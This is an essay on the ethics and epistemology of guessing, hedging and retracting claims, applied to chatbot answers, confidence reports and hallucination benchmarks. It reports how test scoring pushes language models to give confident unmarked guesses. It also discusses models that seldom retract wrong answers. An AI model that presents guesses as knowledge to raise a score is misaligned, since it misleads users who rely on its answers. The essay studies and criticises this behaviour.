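Guesses can also be insincere. Suppose someone bribes the contestant to lose, and he says 1760 although he favours 1756. He has cheated by misrepresenting which answer he favours, but it would be odd to accuse him of lying about the war, since nobody took him to be telling them when it started.

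A forced answer may not show even that much. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that if someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number, such as 457, even if you have very little idea. They therefore distinguish the guess a person says aloud from the guess that person has in mind, and their theory is about the second.

### Being right and being specific

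The main example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Going by past applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, though it is much more likely to be true than "Yale".

Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativity. The expected value of a guess *p* is

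P(*p*) × J^*q*,

where P(*p*) is the probability that the guess is true, *q* is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser values a specific answer. A false guess is worth nothing.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 4 | Value if J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 1.07 | **3.04** |
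| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | **1.36** | 2.72 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who cares only about being right will say "one of the four", and someone who wants a specific answer badly enough will say "Yale". "Not Yale" is never the best answer, whatever the value of J, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true. "Yale or Stanford" is worse than "Yale or Harvard" for the same reason.

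The theory is better at ruling out bad guesses than at choosing among good ones, since each guess in the table is best at some value of J. It also doesn't settle whether to say a guess aloud, because J measures how much the guesser values an informative answer and doesn't directly reflect how much a mistake would harm anyone else.

The idea that a belief is a best guess comes from Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*. He concludes that what we think is partly a choice, like calling heads or tails. Two people may both give a horse a 35% chance, higher than any other horse's, and make exactly the same bets, yet one may think it will win while the other has no view. But Holguín holds that asserting takes stronger evidence than thinking, so either of them would be wrong to say flatly that the horse will win. If he is right, someone who is offering a guess needs to say "I think".

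He also shows that guesses can mislead a listener who combines them. Suppose James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The best guess about the city is London, and the best guess about the country is Germany. If a chatbot gave both answers without marking either as a guess, it would seem to imply that London is in Germany. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) finds a similar conflict between "which?" questions and yes-or-no questions, and argues that a familiar appeal to context doesn't remove it.

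### Tests that treat a blank as an error

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that guessed without being forced to. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers want high scores on well-known tests, and most of those tests discourage that answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave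 no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing can never lower the expected score. A model that answers a thousand questions like the one about the television station and gets 55% right scores 550, compared with zero for a model that declines them all.

Exam candidates face the same incentive, so a student unsure of a date may write "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. In Dorst and Mandelkern's terms, a test that accepts only the exact date makes J, the weight given to informativeness, as high as it can go.

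Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.6 it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 points, and the two figures for Station A give opposite advice:

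- at 70%, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 1.5 = +0.25, so the model should answer;
- at 55%, it is 0.55 − 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.125, so the model should abstain.

A model that acts on its 70% confidence estimate will answer, and will lose about 125 points over a thousand such questions. The penalty therefore lowers the score of an overconfident model even when the model follows the rule as well as it can.

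Some earlier tests penalised errors without stating a threshold. Kalai and colleagues want it stated because no single model can be best for testers with different tolerances for risk unless it knows each tester's tolerance. Stating the threshold also lets testers raise *t* and check whether the model withholds the answers it should. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and they suggest the instruction "Make your best guess even if you are unsure", which makes every answer openly a guess.

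The proposal is a clear improvement on marking alone, but it leaves out the less specific answers that Dorst and Mandelkern allow. Suppose only three stations are possible, with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%. If J is about 2.15, naming one station is worth more than naming none only when its probability exceeds 60%, as in the test. At 55%, "Station A" is worth 0.92, while "one of the three", which is equivalent to a blank, is worth 1. "A or B" is worth 1.10, more than either.

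Kalai and colleagues' rule also gives the same mark to "It was A" and "My guess is A". A model trained on it would learn when not to answer, but it would have no incentive to tell the user that an answer was a guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%.

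The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. At a rate of 17%, the first gives 68 wrong answers and declines 332 questions, so about 10% of its answers are false. At a rate of 60%, the second gives 240 wrong answers, so about 29% of its answers are false.

The rate also doesn't quite measure guessing. It counts confident wrong answers the same way as wrong guesses, and it leaves out guesses that happen to be right. A model can also easily get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

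Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with a rate on AA-Omniscience.

The benchmark's main score adds points for right answers, deducts them for wrong ones and, as Artificial Analysis explains, has no penalty for declining. This amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* at 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13 out of a possible 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, scored 43 and got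 67% of the questions right, so it must have answered about 24% wrong, or roughly 73% of the questions it didn't get right.

Kalai and colleagues worried that special tests for hallucination would have little effect while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Those leaderboards have started to change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in its general Intelligence Index, and not hallucinating a weight of 5%. If the second component is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that answers half the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly and abstains on the rest gains from a further guess only if that guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

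### Whether an unmarked guess wrongs the user

Suppose a manager docks a shop assistant's pay whenever she says "I don't know". A customer asks where the butternut squash is, and she says "Aisle 4", though she has little idea whether it's there. The customer doesn't know she had to answer, so he hears an ordinary assertion. A user is in much the same position when a model trained to do well on tests says "It was A" without qualification, because the pressure to guess came from the training and nothing in the conversation shows it.

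Mandelkern and Dorst might defend the assistant. They say that a customer who asks a grocery clerk where the squash is needs a helpful pointer, not certainty, and "Aisle 4" may be the best the clerk can offer. But "Aisle 4, I think" would be just as helpful, and the customer could then ask somebody else before crossing the shop, so it is hard to see what he gains from an answer without the hedge.

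Marking a guess matters less when a mistake will show up quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) contrasts made-up facts with attempts at new software, which can be useful even if they might not work. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The woman preparing an exhibition catalogue can't test "It was A" that way, and she may not learn of a mistake until she has printed the catalogue.

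A better defence is that people now know chatbots guess, just as racegoers know that nobody can be sure of the winner. But racegoers know that every tip is a guess, whereas chatbot users get known facts and guesses in the same tone. Models also differ so much, from 17% for Grok 4.20 to roughly 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, that knowing they guess hardly helps anyone judge how far to discount a particular answer.

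So an unmarked guess wrongs a user who reasonably takes it for more than a guess and would have acted differently had she known it was one. This is clearest when she has asked the model to answer only if it knows, as in the question about Kalai's birthday. Whoever chose the scoring deserves most of the blame, as the shop's manager would. If she asked for a best guess, the model can answer without a caveat, because her request already makes clear that the answer is a guess.

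### Ticking a box

A multiple-choice question with no option to decline also marks the answer as a guess, at least for the person who set it. A tester who makes a model choose among four stations knows that "A" may mean only that A seemed slightly more likely than the rest, with a probability of perhaps 30%.

Testers have to be careful with forced choices, because the answer doesn't always reveal which option seems most likely. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. They found that 85% of participants chose the second option, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people were comparing the options as guesses. If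 a bank teller like Linda has an 80% chance of being a feminist, the longer description is only slightly less likely and much more informative, so it is the better guess whenever J is above 2.44. A model that has learned from human answers might likewise choose "Station A, in the spring" over "Station A".

When a model can decline to answer, choosing "A" is closer to asserting it than when the model must pick an option, and a reader may fairly expect the choice to reflect more than a slight preference. Artificial Analysis (2026) now includes an option to decline, in ten different wordings, in two of the multiple-choice tests in its Decision Index. The index also takes account of the model's confidence in its chosen option. A right answer always scores above 50 out of 100 and a wrong one below 50, and confidence affects where the score falls within that half.

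When an answer is copied out of a forced-choice format, readers can no longer tell that it may be a guess. Suppose a clinic's software makes a model pick one of five diagnoses and then writes "Diagnosis: pneumonia" in the patient's record. The engineer who built the software knows that the model had to pick something, but a doctor who opens the record sees only a diagnosis. The software should let the model decline to answer, or write "Pneumonia (best guess from a list of five)".

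## Whether a probability claim was wrong once the outcome is known

Suppose a model with no access to the archives is asked on Monday which station a series started on, and it answers "Probably Station A." On Wednesday, someone finds the original schedule, which shows that the series started on Station B. The model named the wrong station, but it didn't claim to be certain, and Station A was more likely than not on Monday's evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the claim was false, but even those who call it false don't think it was improper to make.

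### True on Monday, false on Wednesday

Contextualists think the truth of such a claim depends on the information available where the speaker makes it. On their view, "Probably A" meant roughly that Monday's evidence favoured Station A. That was true, and the schedule doesn't change it. The model needn't take the claim back, just as someone who says "It's Monday" on a Monday needn't take it back on Wednesday.

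The natural reply, "No, it was B", doesn't contradict a claim about Monday's evidence, so it raises the same problem as the user's "20%". In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell use a "might" example to show that appealing to everyone's shared information doesn't always help. Bill asks two strangers in a museum, "Have you checked hall A? The Picasso might be there." Anne answers that it can't be, because they have searched the hall. Bill can't have been claiming that none of them had ruled the hall out, since he had just asked whether they had checked it.

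On MacFarlane's relativist view, "Probably A" was true as assessed on Monday and is false as assessed on Wednesday. His rules permit speakers to assert what is true as assessed from their situation at the time, and require them to retract an earlier claim that is not true as assessed from their situation now. So the model did nothing wrong by making the claim on Monday, but it must retract it on Wednesday.

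Cantwell has proposed a third view, objectivism. It holds that a "might" claim is false from the start if someone who knew all the facts would reject it, though the speaker may be entirely justified in making it. This view is harder to accept for numerical claims because, like the objective-chance reading, it would make both "70% likely" and "55% likely" false.

According to expressivists, the model's claim expressed a credence of about 0.7, and a credence isn't true or false. The model should give up that credence once it has the schedule, but that doesn't make the earlier claim false.

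| | Contextualist | Relativist | Objectivist | Expressivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was "Probably A" true on Monday? | Yes | Yes | No | Neither true nor false |
| Is it true on Wednesday? | Yes | No | No | Neither true nor false |
| Must the model take it back? | No | Yes | Yes | It must give up the credence |
| Was the model at fault for saying it? | No | No | No | No |

The first three columns follow the verdicts that Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell set out for a remark by Anthony Fauci. He said in March 2020 that hydroxychloroquine "might be effective" against Covid-19, and trials later showed that it wasn't effective.

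The last row assumes that the evidence supported the claim, and the 55% record does barely support "probably". A contextualist who relies on that record would call "70% likely" false even if the series had started on Station A. If the user asked which station it was, Station A was the wrong answer on every view, and the dispute is about whether "probably" was wrong too.

### Fat Tony is alive

Relativists appealed to what ordinary speakers would say to support their view, and *Epistemic modals and context* (Knobe and Yalcin, 2014) tested this. In its main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his own death. One expert who has seen the evidence says "Fat Tony is dead", and a more cautious one says "Fat Tony might be dead." In the first experiment, 130 participants, who knew that Tony was alive, were more inclined to call the cautious claim true than false. In the second, 123 people judged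 Tony's own verdict on the experts as he watched them on television, and the result was similar. In the third, both experts learn the truth and say "I was wrong", and 82 people rated whether one of them was right to say so.

A fourth experiment, with 159 people, used an example from MacFarlane. Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants agreed that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, but were much less willing to call it false. When Sally instead said flatly that Joe was in Boston, the two judgments matched.

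Khoo, in *Modal disagreements*, found the same kind of gap between rejecting a claim and calling it false. He asked some participants whether they would answer the cautious expert with something like "No, Fat Tony is alive", and others whether what the expert said was false. His explanation is that people can reject a statement without thinking it false. For example, if someone says that Jim ate some of the cookies, a listener can reply, "No, he ate all of them."

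Under MacFarlane's rule, speakers are required to retract, but Knobe and Yalcin had asked only whether retracting would be appropriate. Kneer reran the Boston story in 2022 with both wordings. The table gives average ratings from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Study | What participants rated | Flat claim | "Might" claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin, second experiment | Tony's verdict that it is true | 2.03 | 4.86 |
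| Knobe and Yalcin, second experiment | Tony's verdict that it is false | 6.77 | 3.19 |
| Knobe and Yalcin, third experiment | The expert was right to say "I was wrong" | 6.53 | 4.04 |
| Khoo, 60 people | What the speaker said is false | 6.10 | 2.42 |
| Khoo, 60 people | I would reply "No, …" | 5.60 | 5.03 |
| Kneer, 159 people | Taking it back is appropriate | not tested | 5.75 |
| Kneer, 159 people | The speaker is required to take it back | not tested | 3.41 |

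Marques independently reached similar conclusions in *Falsity and Retraction*. Kneer reports that Marques's Spanish-speaking participants agreed even less that retraction was required, with an average of 2.9.

Kneer and Marsili (2025), in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, review this work and conclude that the truth of such claims depends on the speaker's situation, not the assessor's, and that people find retraction appropriate but not obligatory. Some relativists now say that a claim can be assessed from either situation, and Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, report data supporting a flexible view of this kind. Kneer and Marsili object that this makes it unclear what result could count against relativism.

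Their conclusion about truth may be too confident, because averages near the middle of a scale can hide a split. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell gave 540 people stories in which a speaker makes a claim at 14:10 and a fact that comes out at 14:12 shows otherwise. Participants also read three conflicting sets of answers, along with criticisms of each, and chose which to approve. On this basis, 58% counted as relativists, 24% as contextualists and 18% as objectivists. Participants as a whole judged in 71% of answers that the "might" claim had been true at 14:10, but in only 21% that it was still true at 14:12.

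Two other results weaken this apparent support for the change of truth value that relativists predict. Participants treated "For all we know, that person is Fred" in almost the same way, with a fall from 71% to 27%, although later discoveries shouldn't affect the truth of a claim about what the speakers knew at 14:10. In 39% of answers, participants also said that even the flat "That person is Fred" had been true at 14:10, when it plainly hadn't been. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell argue that participants could tell truth from justification, because they called the flat claim justified far more often than true. Some participants may still have used "true at 14:10" to mean "reasonable at 14:10".

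A week later, many of the same people read about speakers who refused to retract their claims. In one story, a defence lawyer says that the blood at a crime scene might be planted, a forensic test rules this out, and he stands by his claim. The participants classed as relativists showed no strong tendency to say that such speakers should have retracted. The objectivists showed a stronger tendency to say this, especially those with some training in logic.

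The evidence for a strict duty to retract is weak, and it is fairly well established, at least for "might", that judging a claim false differs from judging that it should be taken back. Results could be different for "probably". "Joe might be in Boston" doesn't imply that he is more likely to be there than not, but "Probably A" does favor A, so people may be readier to call a model wrong if it gave that answer.

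### Three things a speaker may owe

Knobe and Yalcin suggest that to retract a claim is to undo its effect on the conversation. Saying "Probably A" encourages the user to treat Station A as the most likely answer. Once the schedule shows otherwise, the model should retract the claim, whether or not it was false when made, because the user may still act on it. Saying "It turns out it was Station B, so disregard what I said" is enough.

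The model should admit fault only if its report was a bad one given what it had at the time, for example if it had retrieved the schedule but ignored it. Apologizing every time something it called probable turns out to be false would mislead users by suggesting that a better answer had been available.

A speaker may also be obliged to change how it forms such claims. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell point out that people who discover a false factual belief should normally adjust their habits, whereas Bill, the next time he doesn't know which hall a painting is in, should again conclude that it might be in any of them. Probability reports fall in between. The model shouldn't abandon "probably" after one miss, but if it is right only 55% of the time when it says "70%", it should change how it forms those estimates, even if its answer about this series was correct and it has nothing to withdraw.

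*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that the language models of the time could retract their own wrong answers but seldom did. Experiments that altered the models' internal activity indicated that a model fails to retract a wrong answer when it internally believes the answer is right. If this also holds for hedged answers, models will withdraw them mainly when something in the conversation changes what the model believes.

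### What one miss shows

When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 30% of them are wrong, so a single wrong answer is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model's "70%" answers are right 70% of the time and that they are right 55% of the time. The probability of a wrong answer is 0.30 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. After seeing one wrong answer, the tester should raise the probability that the model is overconfident from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

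More answers would soon show whether the model's 70% reports are calibrated. A calibrated model would miss at least 9 of 20 such questions about 11% of the time, but it would miss at least 45 of 100 only about one time in a thousand. A single miss is much stronger evidence against a report of 99%, since a calibrated model would miss on average only once in a hundred such reports. A single miss after a report of 100% shows that the figure was wrong.

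Forecasters often score individual reports with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The penalty is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower penalty is better.

| Report | Penalty if it was B | Penalty if it was A | Average if A is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70% likely that it was A" | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
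| "55% likely that it was A" | 0.3025 | 0.2025 | 0.2475 |

The series started on Station B, so the 70% report gets the larger penalty. But this doesn't show that it was the worse report, because it would have got the smaller penalty if the answer had been A. A speaker who said "10%" on a whim would have been penalised only 0.01. A single score measures how far the figure was from the outcome, not whether the speaker had good reasons for giving it, so it can't show that the speaker was at fault.

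The averages are more informative. Reporting 70% adds 0.0225 to the average penalty per question, the square of the gap between 0.70 and 0.55, and the model could avoid this by reporting 55% instead. It can't reduce the remaining 0.2475 without learning more about television. A high average penalty may therefore mean that the speaker is badly calibrated or only that the questions were hard, so a tester has to check calibration separately.

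### When the user has gone

If the user is still in the conversation when the schedule turns up, the model can correct itself. But by Wednesday she may have closed the window, and a chatbot without memory of past conversations has no record of what it told her. It would be odd to say that the model must still withdraw its claim. Similarly, a woman at a bus stop who says that the last bus has probably gone, and then sees it coming, should call out to the man who has just left, unless he is out of earshot.

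The company that runs the chatbot can tell the user about an error if it has stored the conversation and has a way to contact them. Operators already withdraw some of their models' work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three mathematical papers by an internal model because of errors. That was comparatively easy because OpenAI had published the papers in one place, where readers could see the change.

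Private answers are harder to withdraw. To find everyone who heard "Probably A", the operator would have to search people's conversations, and many would mind that more than a mistake about a television series. The hedge also matters, because it gave users reason not to rely too heavily on the answer. So the duty seems to pass to the operator, but its strength depends on the stakes and on how easily the operator can reach people. For the television question, it may be enough to ensure that the next person who asks gets the right answer. If a chatbot had told users that two medicines were probably safe together, and the operator learned that they weren't, it would owe at least a public notice, and it should write to those users if it could identify them.

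A chatbot with memory could do some of this itself. When the user returned, it could say, "Last week I told you it was probably Station A. The schedule shows it was Station B." If it didn't remember the conversation, it could do the same from a stored transcript, as a new press officer can withdraw a predecessor's statement.

Revising the habit is mostly up to the developer, because a model that is corrected in one conversation for giving "70%" when that is too high will usually give "70%" again in the next. The developer can retrain the model or put the 55% record in its instructions without contacting past users.

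## How listeners should update on a confidence report

A developer who has checked a model's past answers may know that those it gave with 70% confidence were right only 55% of the time. The person who asked about the television station usually sees only the 70% and has to decide how much to believe the answer. Norms of assertion are supposed to help listeners like her by letting them believe flat statements they can't check.

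Credal testimony is telling someone your degree of confidence as information for them to update on. A hearer who is told "It is 70% likely that it was A" could adopt 0.7 as her own credence, combine it with her existing view, or treat it as evidence whose weight depends on the speaker's record. The speaker's sincerity doesn't determine which of these she should do.

### Adopting the speaker's credence

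Adopting the reported figure is the response closest to taking someone at their word. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the right response to an expert, in a special sense of the word. Suppose two people share all their information and agree on a credence, and then one of them collects more evidence. If she returns with a new credence, the other should adopt it, because she now knows everything he does and more.

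A chatbot rarely knows everything its user knows. It may have learned from thousands of television listings, but it doesn't know that she remembers watching the first episode on Station B unless she tells it. Even a speaker with all the evidence can misjudge it. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, how strongly a person believes something generally isn't the same as how reliable they are when they testify to it, just as the model's 70% confidence differs from its 55% record.

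### Combining two opinions

The simplest way to combine two credences is to average them. If the listener's credence in Station A is 0.30 and the model reports 0.70, she ends up at 0.50. Easwaran and colleagues list several faults in this method, including that the result depends on the order in which she hears people. Someone at 0.3 who talks to a person at 0.5 and then to one at 0.8 ends up at 0.6, but in the opposite order she ends up at 0.525.

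Averaging also can't make anyone more confident than the most confident person in the group. Easwaran and colleagues take an example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 0.97 confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 0.96 confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965, although a second opinion that agrees with hers ought to raise it.

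They propose a different rule, which they call Upco. If the listener's credence is *p* and the speaker's is *q*, the listener's new credence is

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Upco gives the doctor a confidence of about 0.999. For Station A it gives 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.21), or 0.50. Averaging gives the same result here only because 0.30 and 0.70 are equally far from 0.50. A listener who started at 0.60 would reach 0.65 by averaging and 0.78 by Upco.

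Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut. They think listeners should use Bayes' rule if they can, but it requires opinions about how likely the speaker was to report each possible figure, and few people have such opinions about a stranger. Upco gives the same result as Bayes' rule if, for instance, a speaker's chance of reporting a figure is proportional to that figure when the claim is true, and to one minus the figure when it is false. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a further argument for Upco, due to Dietrich. When the speaker's and listener's opinions are about objective chances, using Upco amounts to adding the speaker's evidence to the listener's, without the listener having to hear it.

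### Weighing the report by its record

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.30 means odds of 3/7. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the report is no evidence either way.

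Suppose the model names Station A, and its answers to such questions are right 40% of the time overall. The listener faintly remembers Station B, so her credence in A is lower, at 0.30. She then sees that the model reports 70% confidence. How much she should change her credence depends on how often the model reports 70% when it is right and how often it does so when it is wrong.

Testers have marked 1,000 of the model's answers, and 400 were right and 600 wrong. The model had put "70%" on 200 of them. If the listener takes that figure at face value, she will assume that 140 of the 200 were right, which would mean that the model put "70%" on 35% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. This likelihood ratio of 3.5 raises her odds on A from 3/7 to 3/2, a credence of 0.60. In fact only 110 of the 200 were right, so the model put "70%" on 27.5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong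 ones. The correct ratio is about 1.83, which gives her a credence of 0.44, so she should conclude that the answer is probably not A.

Her credence ends below the 55% record because she still remembers Station B. Someone with no memory of the series would start at the model's usual 40% and end at exactly 55%.

The basic Upco rule gives 0.50 because it treats a report of 50% as neutral. Easwaran and colleagues call this the break-even point and let listeners adjust it, for example for a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team. For this model the natural break-even point is 40%, since that is how often its answers are right overall. If the listener makes that change and takes the 70% report at face value, Upco also gives 0.60.

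| Method | Listener starts at 0.30 | Listener starts at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Upco | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Bayes' rule, "70%" at face value | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Bayes' rule, 55% record | 0.44 | 0.73 |

A "70%" answer from the model should raise this listener's credence in Station A from 0.60 to 0.73, even though such answers are right only 55% of the time. That is still better than the model's usual 40%, so the answer is some evidence for Station A, and the listener already had other evidence for it.

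A model that gave 40% every time would be calibrated on these questions but uninformative, like the system that attached 0.6 to everything, because its figure would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Shared sources and copies of a model

Upco and the calculations with Bayes' rule assume that, once we fix whether it was Station A, the listener's evidence doesn't make the model's report any more or less likely. Suppose the listener at 0.60 got her view from a page on a fan website, and the model learned from the same page. Moving to 0.73 would count the page twice. If the page is all she has, and the model's figure already takes it into account, she should go by the record and drop to 0.55. So whether the report should raise or lower her confidence depends on where her own view came from.

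Consulting several copies of a model causes the same trouble. Suppose the listener at 0.30 opens two more chats, and each copy also answers A with "70%" confidence. If she treated the three reports as independent, she would multiply her odds by 1.83 three times and reach 0.73. But the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If the 70% comes from how often the model names A in repeated runs, the first report should also have led her to expect roughly this much agreement, so she should stay close to the 0.44 she reached after that report.

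Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving speakers who aren't independent less weight, by raising each one's likelihood ratio to a power below 1. If the three copies together count as only one speaker, each gets a power of one third, and the listener stays at 0.44. If they count as one and a half, each gets a power of one half, and she reaches 0.52. Choosing the power is hard, and they leave open whether any simple formula covers correlated speakers in general. A tester of language models could avoid the formula by checking how often an answer is right when three copies agree on it. Models from different companies probably fall between copies and independent speakers, since they learn from much of the same text.

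Agreement can also deserve less weight when both speakers are estimating a chance. Suppose two friends know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and each has a credence of 0.6 in heads. Applying Upco to these credences gives 0.69, which is higher than either possible chance of heads. Easwaran and colleagues would instead have the friends apply Upco to their credences about which coin they have, and then calculate their credence in heads, which comes to about 0.62.

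### What users make of an answer

Real listeners seldom have a track record to go by, so they rely on the wording. In early experiments based on models from 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers about capital cities. The participants saw only how each answer began. They relied on answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on plain statements nearly as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

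*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o on trivia, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the usual measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 and the people scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so the models had information about their own reliability that readers didn't get.

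A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave weight to length even though its likelihood ratio was about 1.

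Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Among these, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A good confidence report may therefore help a listener mainly by prompting her to look for the answer elsewhere.

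The models in that study are old, but newer work suggests that listeners still respond to cues that aren't evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the answers were wrong. Some participants checked everything, and others never felt the need to check.

Listeners can misread a confidence report even when it is a number. Most of the people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but they disagreed about what the system was reporting confidence in, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked the answer. A listener who believes that will give the report far too much weight, even if the system reports its confidence sincerely. Words add another step, because the listener has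 to turn "likely" into a rough number, and Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* that models' choices of such words don't reliably track the numbers they are given.

### Learning a speaker's record

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people coloured dots for a second, then gave them an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants used the stated confidence to judge whether the verdict was right. It was their only clue, because the two colours had equal numbers of dots. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

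For one group, the AI was overconfident, and its verdicts were more likely right than wrong only when its stated confidence was above 75%. These participants judged correctly in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. For another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it reported higher confidence. Such reports are just as informative to someone who knows about the reversal, but 44% of this group failed to learn it.

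Li and Steyvers describe the correction that people learn with a simple equation. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is how likely the listener thinks the answer is to be right, then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the listener's general trust in the speaker, and *w* is how much weight she gives to differences in confidence. Feedback changes both. A listener with *w* at 1 and *b* at about −0.65 would treat a report of 70% as 55% and a report of 90% as about 82%. Participants began with *b* above zero, and thought an AI that reported 50% would be right about 65% of the time.

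The experiment gave people no view of their own to combine with the AI's, and it gave them feedback immediately. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something closer to ordinary use. In their first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the experimenters had told to argue for a particular answer. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student's first answer. If it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of students switched to its answer, and if it had been wrong in all four, 61% did. Students had been unsure about the last question, so about 40% might have switched by chance. Even so, a listener who has just seen a speaker get four two-option questions wrong has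 little reason to move towards its answer.

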